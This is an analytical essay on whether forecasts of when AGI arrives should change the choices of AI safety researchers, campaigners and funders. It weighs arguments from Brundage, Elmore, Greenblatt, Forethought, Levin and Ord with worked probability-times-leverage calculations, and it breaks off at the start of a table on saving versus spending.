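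Brundage has since changed his mind about the value of forecasting. In 2022, surveys already showed that AI researchers considered AGI this century plausible, and government reports mentioned it without ridicule, so he thought more evidence of this kind was unlikely to convince anyone who still doubted. In October 2024 he left OpenAI, which Fortune (2024) reported had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in published research. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that most policymakers won't act unless they see a situation as urgent, so if it is urgent, somebody has to explain credibly why. By then he wanted more measurements of AI capabilities, with extrapolations from them, although he acknowledged that policy could still move slowly even if forecasting became very rigorous.

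This reversal is narrower than it looks. A forecast can persuade a minister to act without changing which action is best, and Brundage did not clearly withdraw his claim that many policies suit any timeline. But he did give a counterexample. In 2022 he had said that a compelling case of different timelines leading to substantially different policies would change his view. Two years later, he expected dozens of companies to have AI systems capable of causing catastrophes within the next few years at most. That left little time to set up new institutions, so he was particularly interested in what governments could do with their existing legal powers and in how the EU would implement its AI Act. With 20 years to prepare, governments would presumably have had more time to set up new institutions. But this example compares a few years with a few decades, so it is weaker evidence that policymakers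 should distinguish between ten years and thirty.

### How much does five years matter?

Another commenter on *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, who did technical safety research, guessed that 25–50% of AI safety researchers would find better timeline estimates quite useful for choosing what to work on. With five years left before AGI, this researcher would probably scale up the most promising existing methods despite their flaws. With ten, they would aim for conceptual progress that people could scale up later. With 20, it would make sense to spend more effort on clarifying the problems, mentoring and building the field.

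The researcher suggested that what matters is something like the logarithm of the deadline. The difference between five and ten years is then very important, and the difference between 20 and 25 much less so. For two deadlines *a* and *b*, the size of the difference is ln(*b*/*a*):

| Deadlines compared | Difference in years | ln(*b*/*a*) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 25 years | 5 | 0.22 |
| 5 and 10 years | 5 | 0.69 |
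| 10 and 30 years | 20 | 1.10 |

On this logarithmic measure, the difference between ten and thirty years matters about 1.6 times as much as the difference between five and ten. The measure therefore supports ignoring small revisions to a distant date, but it conflicts with Wentworth, who uses ten versus thirty years as an example of a difference that rarely affects decisions.

A logarithm is a reasonable choice because it depends on the proportional change in the time available. Five more years would double the length of a five-year programme but lengthen a 20-year programme by only a quarter. But a logarithm can't be right at the extremes. It treats going from one day to two as equivalent to going from ten years to 20, though nobody can do much alignment research in one or two days. And the difference between 50 and 100 years will hardly affect a researcher who plans to retire in 30.

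Between those extremes, the disagreement with Wentworth is about how long useful projects take. If nearly everything worth doing produces results within five years, the best choice of projects should change at a threshold of about five years and little after that. If useful projects vary widely in length, each large increase in the time available will make some new ones worthwhile. The researcher's plans for ten and 20 years suggest that lengths do vary, but they are one person's plans. Wentworth's critics would have a stronger case if they named several valuable alignment programmes that need more than a decade and produce little before then.

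By the same reasoning, revisions matter more as AGI gets closer. At the end of 2026, moving a median from 2050 to 2045 changes the logarithm of the years remaining by about 0.23, while moving it from the end of 2030 to the end of 2028 changes it by 0.69. Someone who was right to ignore a five-year revision in 2020 might now have to take a two-year revision seriously.

### Choosing a project that suits every date

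In 2025 Holly Elmore argued that people should choose projects that don't depend on revisions to timeline estimates. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced AI models until it is safe to continue. She thinks people have known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe is too high and too close, and that they should now be working on solutions. In her view, a pause would be a good thing to ask for whether AI progresses faster or slower than expected. She suspects that plans that change with every new forecast were too fragile to begin with. She does say that a good estimate can inform people's work and help them reach the public.

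Elmore has seen people abandon projects that might have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which turns out to be worse. She thinks they treat the median AGI forecast as a deadline and count a project as worthless if it finishes later. Suppose a project will produce one unit of useful work in its first year, two in its second, three in its third and four in its fourth, and the median for AGI is two years away. With a constant hazard rate, the chances of reaching the end of each year before AGI are 71%, 50%, 35% and 25%. The project's expected output is about 3.8 units, and more than half of that comes from the third and fourth years, after the median. Dropping the project because it "won't finish in time" would be a mistake even if the forecast is right.

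This is a good argument against changing plans every month, but it is less convincing against larger revisions. One person who replied to Elmore agreed about the monthly changes but thought timelines had shortened so much between 2022 and 2024 that many people should reassess their plans. Another commenter thought timelines got too much attention in policy, since a government facing 90% unemployment would need the same policies whether it had five years or seven, but added that the politics might still be different.

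PauseAI can ask for the same policy on any AGI timeline, but its choice of allies and its budget should still depend on the date. If the main decisions about AI come before January 2029, the current US administration will make them, and campaigners will need influence with Republicans. If they come later, Democratic contacts are about as likely to be useful as Republican ones. Other replies raised the question of how quickly a campaign should spend its money and use up its volunteers. Campaigners also need to consider whether a frightening but limited AI accident is likely to come early enough to change public opinion.

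People also disagree about when to ask for a pause. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that pushing for one too early might spoil the chance of getting it when it would matter most, while AI is improving extremely quickly. When a reader raised this argument with Elmore, she said that trying to time the request was too clever. She thought people need to have heard of a pause before a crisis to see it as the answer, and she expected her movement to gain influence by campaigning. Another commenter supported her by citing a political science finding that presidents who get laws through Congress tend to find it easier to pass more. But this finding is about successes, so it is weaker evidence about a movement that asks early and loses. If Shulman is right, campaigners need to know roughly when the critical period will come, but if Elmore is right, they can start now whatever the date.

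### Does a nearer date favour slowing AI?

Timelines may also affect how much effort should go into slowing AI. Michael Dickens, commenting on the philosopher Toby Ord's essay about timelines, argued that the field does relatively too much work on solving alignment and too little on gaining time. The sooner AGI arrives, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment first, which makes alignment research look less promising. He noted that the comparison also depends on how achievable each goal is.

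Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, makes a related argument about dangers that would remain even if alignment succeeded, such as misuse of AI, permanent mass unemployment and the mistreatment of AI systems. People usually propose more research on each. In his comment on Ord, Dickens said this won't work if timelines are short, and that he had seen almost no research reports on these problems that considered how to solve them in that case. The best answer he had found was a pause. He leaned towards a pause on longer timelines too, but was less sure, because some research programmes might then be the better choice.

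A simple calculation supports the direction of his argument. Suppose researchers work at a constant rate for the *T* years before AGI, and their chance of success depends on the total work they do. Delaying AGI by *d* years increases that total by a fraction *d*/*T*. A one-year delay therefore adds 33% if AGI is three years away, 10% if it is ten years away and about 3% if it is thirty years away. To get the same benefit by hiring, funders would have to enlarge the field by those percentages and keep it that size until AGI arrived. So a campaign with a given chance of winning a one-year delay is worth ten times as many extra researchers if AGI is three years away as it is if AGI is thirty years away.

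The calculation leaves out how hard the delay would be to achieve. Governments might be more willing to act when the danger is obvious, but companies close to building AGI might also resist harder. If AI systems speed up safety research as they improve, the last year before AGI could be the most productive, which would strengthen the case for delaying at that point. Shulman gives a similar reason for waiting.

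Delay also has drawbacks. People who expect advanced AI to cure diseases and reverse ageing point out that more than a million people die every week, so delaying it by a year could lead to tens of millions more deaths. That toll is roughly the same for each year of delay, whether AGI is three years away or thirty. A year's delay helps research proportionally more when AGI is near, so someone who accepts both estimates could reasonably support a delay if AGI is near but oppose one if it is far off.

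Kokotajlo's position fits this pattern. According to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he co-wrote, proposes delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) so that its disruptive effects don't outweigh its benefits. But Kokotajlo also believes advanced AI would be very dangerous, which would be a reason to want a delay on almost any timeline. His support for a delay is therefore only weak evidence that it results from his short timeline.

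### Is more forecasting worth the cost?

Someone can think that the arrival date matters a great deal and still think that more research into it would be a waste. In the earlier example of a foundation choosing between two projects, knowing the date for certain was worth ten times as much as a realistic study, so an amount worth paying for certainty could be far too much to pay for the study.

Wentworth argues that the date itself seldom matters. Brundage's essay is mainly about whether further research on timelines is worth the effort. He thought timelines deserved much more attention than a random topic and had worked on them himself. But people had already spent at least dozens of working years on the question, possibly hundreds or thousands, and he expected diminishing returns. He didn't know how much time people were currently spending on it, so he did not say how far they should cut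 back.

A commenter on Wentworth's argument also preferred the weaker claim. The commenter suggested that forecasters had given timelines so much attention because far more people are deciding whether to work on AI safety at all than are choosing between approaches to alignment, and evidence that AGI could come soon helps to persuade them. Persuading them doesn't require a precise estimate; a moderate chance of AGI within a few decades may be enough, as Bensinger's thresholds also implied. Some campaigners are even less specific, and say only that superhuman AI will probably arrive within the listener's lifetime. One writer who favours this approach conceded, when challenged, that most technical researchers need a more specific date.

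Several critics wanted forecasters to study other questions. One wanted forecasts of how important AI will be as a political issue, and what the public will think of it, by the time AGI arrives. Another, who had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, wanted dates for narrower dangers, such as drone swarms that can assassinate heads of state, or fake video so convincing that soldiers can't trust orders from their own commanders. A reader of Elmore's essay argued that timeline models depend mostly on a few assumptions, such as whether AI can rapidly speed up its own development, and that forecasters waste effort refining the less important numbers. These are good suggestions, but the last is a proposal for better timeline research.

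Forecasting can also do harm. Brundage thought that people concerned about AI risk might damage their reputation if they seemed preoccupied with speculation, although he called this his weakest argument. One commenter had seen the opposite. Their acquaintances took the risk more seriously after reading Karnofsky's posts and Cotra's forecast than after reading about alignment. A more worrying possibility is that investors will believe the forecasts but not share the concern about safety, and so put more money into building AGI quickly.

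Brundage's claim that forecasters had already made the easy improvements looks partly doubtful. Even if further argument about old evidence can't change a forecast much, new measurements still can, as the response to METR's report on Anthropic showed. Paying for such measurements could be worthwhile for a funder whose choices depend on whether AGI is one year away or five.

Most researchers don't face that decision, because they can use forecasts without making their own. They can read the main ones in an afternoon and check whether a planned project would still be worthwhile if the earlier dates are right. Making a new forecast could take months, and specialists would probably still do it better. A researcher who agrees with Brundage about how much time the debate takes can stop arguing about timelines and still use the published estimates to choose between a two-year project and a 15-year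 one.

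## Should effort go to the scenarios in which AGI comes soon?

Researchers who share a forecast that spreads AGI's arrival over several decades can still disagree about which years to prepare for. Preparing for AGI in 2028 might mean testing the safety of existing models, while preparing for it in 2045 might mean training for a career in government, and most people can't do both. Some think they should prepare mainly for early dates even if later ones are more likely.

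### Probability times leverage

The usual rule is to weigh each possible date by its probability times its leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if AGI arrives then. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late, and an hour's work does five times as much good in the early case. Preparing for early AGI scores 0.2 × 5 = 1 and preparing for late AGI scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the hour is better spent on the early case even though it is less likely.

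Leverage falls as more people prepare for the same date, because they do the most useful work first. A large field should therefore move people to the dates with higher scores until the scores are equal, which usually means spreading effort over many dates. One person can't change the scores much, so they can prepare for whichever date has the highest score.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this reasoning into a model. He compared AGI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with AGI that arrives 20 to 70 years away ("later"). He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten, so each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One extra unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work the problem will receive before the deadline. The value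 of a little extra work is proportional to

*p* × *n* / *r*,

where *p* is the probability of that arrival date and *n* is how relevant today's work will be to the problem people actually face. Today's work is likely to be more relevant if AGI comes soon, because it will probably resemble existing systems more closely.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare scenarios in which AGI comes soon with ones in which it comes later. By their median estimates, the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, and today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it. They also expected the later scenario to receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the less likely early scenario was about three times as valuable.

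That calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work on each problem grows exponentially from whatever people have already done. Adding 1% to the work so far then adds 1% to the total at every future date, which improves the chance of success equally whenever the deadline comes. The comparison therefore uses the amount of past work on each problem, not future work. The researchers thought three times as much past work had gone into the later problem, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. On this assumption, work on the later problem was about 1.5 times as valuable.

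He expected the truth to be somewhere between the two models and concluded that neither problem was overwhelmingly more important. The estimates don't support a stronger conclusion, because the first model gives a ratio of 0.12 with everyone's lowest answers and 153 with their highest. The probabilities have also changed since 2015. If AGI soon is now as likely as AGI later, and the other estimates still hold, the models give ratios of 15 to 1 and 3 to 1 in favour of early dates. But the other estimates have probably changed too, because much of the safety research since 2015 has been on systems like today's, which makes early AGI less neglected.

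### The case for early dates

In a 2026 comment on Toby Ord's essay about timelines, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, agreed with Ord that people should spread their forecasts over a wide range of dates. But he thought most people, or at least most of the talent, should focus on short timelines.

Part of Greenblatt's reason is that few people will have time to work on the problem if AGI comes soon, so each of them matters more. The work is also easier to target when less will change before it is used. In a 2026 Multiplier post that draws on Greenblatt's arguments, Trevor Levin writes that if AGI is close, people can already guess which companies will build it, roughly how they will do so, and which politicians will be in charge. Greenblatt also thinks that early AGI would be more dangerous, so a given effort could remove more risk, and that people reason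 better about concrete situations than remote ones.

Greenblatt put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. On these figures, work on scenarios where this happens within two and a half years needs three times the leverage of work on all later scenarios to deserve equal weight, while work on scenarios within five years needs no extra leverage. His estimates have shifted, though. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15% to slightly below 30%, and warned that such guesses were unstable. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), that he expected full automation around 2030 or 2031.

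Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to be fairly useful if timelines turn out to be longer, and thinks the reverse is less often true. Delaney makes a similar point about changing plans in *What timelines to act on* (2026). If AGI turns out to be further away, people who prepared for an early date have time to do something else, whereas people who prepared for a late date may find out too late that AGI is coming sooner. One commenter concluded that people should do short-timeline work now and long-timeline work later, if there is still time. This works for research that can wait, but not for projects that take 15 years no matter when they start.

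The argument from neglect is hard to dispute in principle, but estimates of its size vary widely. In an older discussion of academic careers, one commenter calculated that if the field kept growing at its pace at the time, it would put almost 1,000 times as much total effort into AGI that was 20 years away as into AGI that was five years away. After allowing for other factors, the commenter valued work on a problem about ten times less for each decade it was delayed. Another participant would have guessed three to five times less. The figure of 1,000 requires the field to grow by nearly 60% a year for 20 years. With growth of 20% a year, the ratio is about 25. That is still a large difference, but a late scenario could make up for it by being more probable and offering better opportunities.

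Delaney weighed a longer list of considerations on both sides and guessed that people should perhaps focus on the 30th percentile of their timeline, the date by which they think AGI has a 30% chance of having arrived. With a constant hazard rate, that date is about half as far away as the median. Someone with a ten-year median would plan mainly for AGI in about five years, and someone with a thirty-year median for AGI in about 15. Delaney called this very simplistic, and in theory people should consider every date. Still, focusing on early dates needn't mean planning only for next year.

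### Is a future saved in 2035 worth more?

Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill think this debate leaves out something important. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from an organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, they argue that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on what kind of future people would have without one. If early AGI would leave a few people in control of the world, preventing a takeover would still be worthwhile, but less valuable than preventing one in a better-prepared world. For work against takeover, leverage is therefore

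reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover.

They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research and development:

| By the end of | Likely leader | State of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | One of today's leading US companies | Much like the present, with limited use of AI outside software and no binding international agreements on transformative AI; probably a rapid takeoff driven by software |
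| 2035 | Probably the US, but possibly a new company, a government project or China | Governments and companies have had years to get used to AI; probably a slower takeoff |
| 2045 | The US or China, about equally likely | AI is part of most economic activity; probably the slowest takeoff, perhaps with plenty of human-level AI labour available to help manage it |

A slower takeoff gives institutions more warning of problems and more help from AI in solving them. Eight or 18 extra years would also allow more progress in science, philosophy and the design of institutions. But Taylor and MacAskill expect China to have more influence over AGI if it comes late, and they think a Chinese victory would be much more likely to concentrate power in very few hands. A war between great powers or an engineered pandemic could also do lasting damage in the extra years before superintelligence.

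To combine these effects, the authors estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future, given no AI takeover. They split it into four conditions and each estimated the chance of meeting them, assuming in each row that the world had met the conditions above it:

| Condition | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
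| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| They think well about their values and can strike bargains with others | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.157 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042 |

MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor, mainly because he sets a higher standard for good enough values. This doesn't affect the choice between dates, which depends only on the relative value of a future saved at each date. A future saved in 2035 is worth 1.29 times as much as one saved in 2027 on Taylor's estimates, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. If the two scenarios were equally likely, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points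 (MacAskill) in the 2027 scenario.

The table corrects the products Forethought printed for 2045. Taylor's four factors multiply to about 0.157, but the note has 0.14, which makes 2045 look worse than her estimates imply. With the correct product, a future saved in 2035 is worth 1.75 times as much as one saved in 2045, instead of 1.93 times. MacAskill's printed figure of 0.043 should be 0.042, a difference that may be due to rounding. Neither correction affects the comparison between 2035 and 2027.

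That comparison has a different weakness, which is that most of the advantage of 2035 comes from the two rows of the table that are hardest to estimate. Moving from 2027 to 2035 improves the row on values by 14% for Taylor and 22% for MacAskill, and the row on reflection and bargaining by 10% and 21%. Taylor calls her numbers there "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main thing that makes the early future less valuable, but the first row improves by only 5% and 8%. Concentrated power also partly explains the improvement in the row on values, since 100 rulers could be nearly as bad as 20.

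The authors initially thought that later AGI would probably lead to a better future, because early AGI seemed so chaotic, but they became much less sure once they considered China's growing influence. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They consider their numbers less important than the general point that the value of the future matters as well as the risk. That seems right. A ratio of 1.3 or 1.5 is also small compared with the differences people claim in how neglected the scenarios are, so it could change the decision only when the other considerations are nearly balanced.

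### Different advice for researchers and funders

Forethought's advice depends on what a person has to offer. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on the early scenario, because they might well reduce risk by 50% more in it. It thinks funders should concentrate on dates closer to 2035. If AGI comes by 2027, there will be too few capable people and organisations to use tens of billions of dollars well. With more time, funders could expand gradually, and might eventually be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that can do research as well as humans.

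They also argue that longer timelines give people who care about safety time to increase their money, numbers and knowledge. They cite historical growth of 10–25% a year in effective altruism, a movement that funds and staffs much AI safety work. At those rates, resources would grow two- to sixfold in the eight years between their 2027 and 2035 scenarios. A footnote in the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, bases the 25% rate on money committed to the movement, which rose from $10 billion in 2015 to $46 billion in 2021. The 2021 total included $16.5 billion from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. The 25% rate excludes the FTX money, but its loss shows that resources can also shrink.

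Growth alone doesn't determine which date offers more leverage, because other people's spending will grow too. If returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, a group's effect depends roughly on its share of the total effort. A foundation that triples its budget while everyone else triples theirs would then have about the same effect as before. Forethought itself expects governments and other institutions to spend much more on takeover risk by the later dates, which would leave fewer great opportunities for everyone else.

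The note disagrees most clearly with Greenblatt about work to make the future better if there is no takeover, such as preventing a coup that uses AI. That work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover. Taylor and MacAskill think this is more likely on longer timelines, so they tentatively advise people who do such work to plan for dates like 2045. They aren't sure, because safety researchers have unusually good access to the leading AI companies now and might lose it if a government, or China, took the lead. Greenblatt described the case for focusing this work on longer timelines as the counterargument he was most sympathetic to. It would require a large share of all effort to go into such work, and the work to have more leverage on long timelines. He doubted both claims but was very uncertain.

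The authors also mention a reason early AGI might be safer. It would probably be built with methods similar to today's, which train models on enormous amounts of human writing. Those models acquire a good understanding of human values, which may make them easier to train to behave well than systems that learned only by winning games. The authors still believe the overall risk is lower if AGI comes later, but anyone who thinks early AGI would be less dangerous has less reason to accept Greenblatt's argument from risk.

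### A master's degree or a job?

Levin's post for Multiplier applies the rule to a career decision. Someone is considering a master's degree in public policy that would run from January 2027 to December 2028. From graduation through the end of 2036, it would make them 40% more effective than going straight into an entry-level job would. If they simply assume that transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2033, they can work for seven years without the degree or five years with it. The options are then equally good, because 5 × 1.4 = 7.

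Levin, like Elmore, thinks it is a mistake to treat the median as a deadline. He would rather ask when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. Greenblatt endorsed a rough distribution of these decisions that is noticeably later than his forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Levin multiplied it by guesses about leverage:

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Product | Share after weighting |
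|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13 | 13% |

Levin concludes that the degree is the better choice without the leverage weights but the worse choice with them. A simple calculation, which is not his own, shows why. If a student achieves nothing while studying, and each year's work affects only decisions made in the same period, then without the weights the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 and the job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. With the weights, the degree scores 1.4 × (24 + 19) ≈ 60 and the job scores 44 + 24 + 19 = 87. The years after 2036 don't affect the comparison, because by then the degree makes no difference.

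The multipliers are the least reliable part of the example. Levin took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, and says they may be "totally wrong". But the job is better even with a multiplier much smaller than three. If work before 2029 has *m* times the leverage of work from 2029 to 2036, the job scores 15*m* + 45 and the degree scores 63, so the job is better whenever *m* is above 1.2. With *m* at three, the degree would have to double the person's effectiveness to tie.

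Forethought's estimates could raise that threshold. If the survey's respondents considered only risk reduction, not the value of the future, their multiplier should be divided by 1.29 or 1.54. (This uses the 2027 and 2035 scenarios as stand-ins for Levin's periods.) The job would then be better only if early work reduced risk about 1.5 or 1.8 times as effectively as later work. That is still well below three, but high enough that someone who gives little weight to neglect might reasonably choose the degree.

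The simple calculation also understates the case for starting work now, because a policy someone helps write in 2027 may shape decisions in 2031. It understates the case for the degree if a student can do useful work during the course, or if the first two years of an entry-level job have little influence. These personal circumstances could easily matter more than a revised forecast. Levin isn't advising everyone to skip graduate school. He notes that a degree is a relatively flexible investment because it would be useful in many situations, whereas research designed for a distant date depends on guessing what AI development will look like by then.

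### What if success is likely only when AGI is late?

Some people who are very pessimistic about early AGI draw the opposite conclusion to Greenblatt's. They think that if there is almost no hope of surviving AGI in the next few years, it makes sense to prepare for scenarios with more time. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", after card players' habit of assuming they will draw the one card that can still win the game.

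In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), former MIRI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wrote that he thought everyone would die if AGI came within five years, because nobody would have solved alignment by then. He advised people who couldn't help on that schedule to stop worrying about it and work on things that would help in 20 or 50 years. He gave AGI only a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years, with a median around 2075, so he would have had good reason to prepare for late dates even if he had been more hopeful about early AGI. A commenter on MIRI's 2021 conversations guessed that its leaders would accept the milder claim that, if things went well, AGI probably took surprisingly long to arrive.

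Suppose early and late AGI are equally likely, and humanity has a 2% chance of coming through safely if AGI is early and a 10% chance if it is late. If humanity does come through safely, the chance that AGI was late is 10/12, or 83%. But this doesn't show which scenario to work on, because the value of that work depends on how much it changes the chance of success.

One common assumption is that the chance of success follows a logistic curve as efforts improve, rising slowly at first, steeply around 50% and slowly again near 100%. A small improvement then raises a probability *p* by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). Here is the gain from an improvement of 0.1 in the logarithm of the odds, for a pessimist and an optimist:

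| | Chance of success | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, early AGI | 2% | 0.2 percentage points |
| Pessimist, late AGI | 10% | 0.9 points |
| Optimist, early AGI | 40% | 2.4 points |
| Optimist, late AGI | 80% | 1.6 points |

The pessimist gets more than four times as much from working on late AGI as on early AGI, while the optimist gets 1.5 times as much from working on early AGI as on late. This reconciles two considerations that Delaney lists on opposite sides. People who think the overall risk is low should expect most of it to come from unusually early AGI, so they should work on early scenarios. People who think the risk is very high should work on late scenarios, because those offer some hope. Two people can therefore share the same timeline and the same rule but choose differently because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

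In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky disputes the pessimist's starting point, arguing that humanity isn't at the bottom of the logistic curve and that things could go many different ways, so every improvement helps. If he is right, giving up on early AGI misses some of the most valuable opportunities. The pessimist's calculation also assumes that the same effort improves the odds equally whether AGI comes early or late. If neglect makes effort five times as effective in the early case, that cancels the pessimist's advantage from waiting.

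Another participant in the MIRI discussion applied similar reasoning to the methods that might produce AGI. Suppose current machine learning has a 75% chance of producing it first, but a talented person could raise the chance of making it safe by only one percentage point. Suppose another approach has a 10% chance of producing it first, and the same person could raise the chance of making it safe by 20 points. The expected gains are 0.75 and 2 percentage points, so the less likely approach is the better one to work on. The numbers are invented, and it is easy to invent large gains for an approach that nobody has tried. A reply suggested that Yudkowsky saw many ways events could turn out better than expected, each too unlikely to justify concentrating on it. Late AGI is a broader possibility than any single new method, so it is safer to plan around.

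### Spreading effort over a broad distribution

Ord bases his own advice on how little anyone knows about when transformative AI will arrive. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from about three years away to more than 100. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little to prepare for an early date. He argues that they should give it more weight than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least ready for it. But he suspects that specialists in AI risk have gone beyond hedging against early AGI and started betting on it.

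Ord expands on this in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He grants that short-timeline work is more concrete and more neglected, but objects to telling everyone to choose only quick projects. The risk that AGI arrives first might reduce the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even by half, but the project would still be well worth starting if it would otherwise do ten times as much good.

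The top of that range is more realistic than it may appear. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, as Ord believes, and work has three times as much leverage if it does. The early scenarios then account for 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 of a total of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so a five-year project misses about 43% of the available value. To match a quick project that helps whenever AGI arrives, it would need to be 1.75 times as good. That is a substantial disadvantage but not a prohibitive one, and some people will have a slow option that is even better than that, as Ord thought of the book he once nearly didn't write.

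Ord wants the community as a whole to cover the possible dates, with people specialising according to what they can do rather than each dividing their time between all the dates. He thinks someone inside an AI company should keep working on what the company does next, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it. Delaney agrees, and adds that a high-school student and an official in a key government job should aim at different dates even if they have the same forecast. Ord also warns against choosing a plan to avoid regret. A person who spends four years on a project that AGI then makes useless may feel like a "chump", but may still have made the right choice given what they knew.

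Benson-Tilsen points out that a group whose members choose projects separately can get the balance between short and long timelines wrong, even if everyone's forecast is accurate. If funders think AGI will probably come within ten years, and each pays for only the few projects it ranks highest, all of them will choose projects that help within ten years. A project that helps only in 30 years gets nothing, although a group that planned together should give it some funding. People then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect to get funding, and funders see no good ones to support.

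To avoid this, people need to know what everyone else is doing. Suppose early AGI is 30% likely and late AGI 70% likely, and today's work is twice as relevant to the early case. With logarithmic returns, the best split is proportional to 0.3 × 2 and 0.7 × 1, which is 46% of all effort on early AGI and 54% on late AGI. If the field actually puts 80% into early AGI, the next researcher would do 4.7 times as much good by preparing for late AGI. If it puts only 20% into early AGI, the next researcher would do 3.4 times as much good by preparing for that. (The 46% refers to all the work done before AGI arrives. Today's share for early AGI should be higher, because work on late AGI can continue for longer.)

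Nobody in this debate seems to have a reliable count of how much effort goes to each timeline. Ord worried that specialists concentrate too much on early dates, and a reader of Forethought's note thought the community badly neglected medium and long timelines. Dickens disagreed with Ord and said the field was poorly prepared for early AGI. Levin doubted that the present allocation was far from the one his weights imply. Delaney suggested analysing how much effort goes to each date, and a commenter wanted a table showing how useful each type of work would be on each timeline. The analysis and the table would probably be more useful to a funder than another small revision to the median estimate, since the same forecast can support opposite advice depending on what other people are already doing.

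### When a named date passes

People who prepare for early AGI can also lose credibility if they say publicly when they expect it and it doesn't come. Cotton-Barratt worried in 2015 that if many people worked on early AGI and seemed confident it was near, the field would look silly when it didn't arrive, and would find it harder to get attention for later scenarios. He thought people could guard against this. He also thought fear of looking foolish was already keeping researchers away from early scenarios, since someone who spends 20 years preparing for an unlikely event will usually seem to have wasted the time.

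Ord thinks *AI 2027* has made the problem more pressing. *AI 2027* used the year as an important illustration, but many journalists reported it as a precise prediction. A critic commenting on Ord's essay thought the scenario should have used a date between 2028 and 2030, because the public would dismiss the whole warning if 2027 passed uneventfully. A co-author replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, that changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work, and that a plausible year was acceptable if they were open about their forecasts. Others defended an early date, arguing that the public needs to hear about serious risks that could arrive sooner than expected, even if they probably won't.

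Both sides have a point, and we can compare them by multiplying probability by leverage. Suppose a campaign names a year by which AGI has a 27% chance of arriving, as 2028 did in Kokotajlo's earlier forecast. If AGI comes by then, the campaign increases its supporters' influence by 10%, and if not, it reduces it by 10%. Without leverage weights, the expected result is a loss, because 0.27 × 10 = 2.7 is less than 0.73 × 10 = 7.3. If influence is three times as valuable in the early case, the result is a very small gain, because 3 × 2.7 = 8.1 is more than 7.3. The effects on influence are made up, but the example shows why people who believe strongly in early leverage are more willing to risk their reputations.

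A public statement about timelines doesn't have to name a single year. Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters "can't rule out" AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another commenter proposed giving the three dates by which AGI has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arriving. A reader objected that most of their friends would find three numbers more confusing than one, which is probably true, but a minister or a foundation can cope with them. The year someone prepares for can also differ from the year they announce. A researcher can spend 2027 preparing for AGI in 2028, because work on that scenario has the most leverage, while telling anyone who asks that AGI will more likely arrive in the 2030s.

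## Should a funder spend now or save for later?

Unlike a researcher's time, money that a foundation doesn't spend on AI safety this year earns a return and can pay for more work later, provided AGI hasn't arrived by then. Whether AGI is ten or thirty years away can therefore reverse a funder's decision to spend now or save, though Wentworth thought that difference rarely affects decisions.

### What a saved dollar is worth

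Suppose a foundation earns 5% a year after inflation, and its money can do nothing to prevent an AI takeover once AGI exists. Over ten years a dollar grows to about $1.65. Multiplying that by the chance that AGI has not yet arrived, from the constant-hazard formula, gives the dollar's expected value compared with spending it today:

| Median | Chance of no AGI within ten years | Value of $1 held for ten years |
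|---|---|---|
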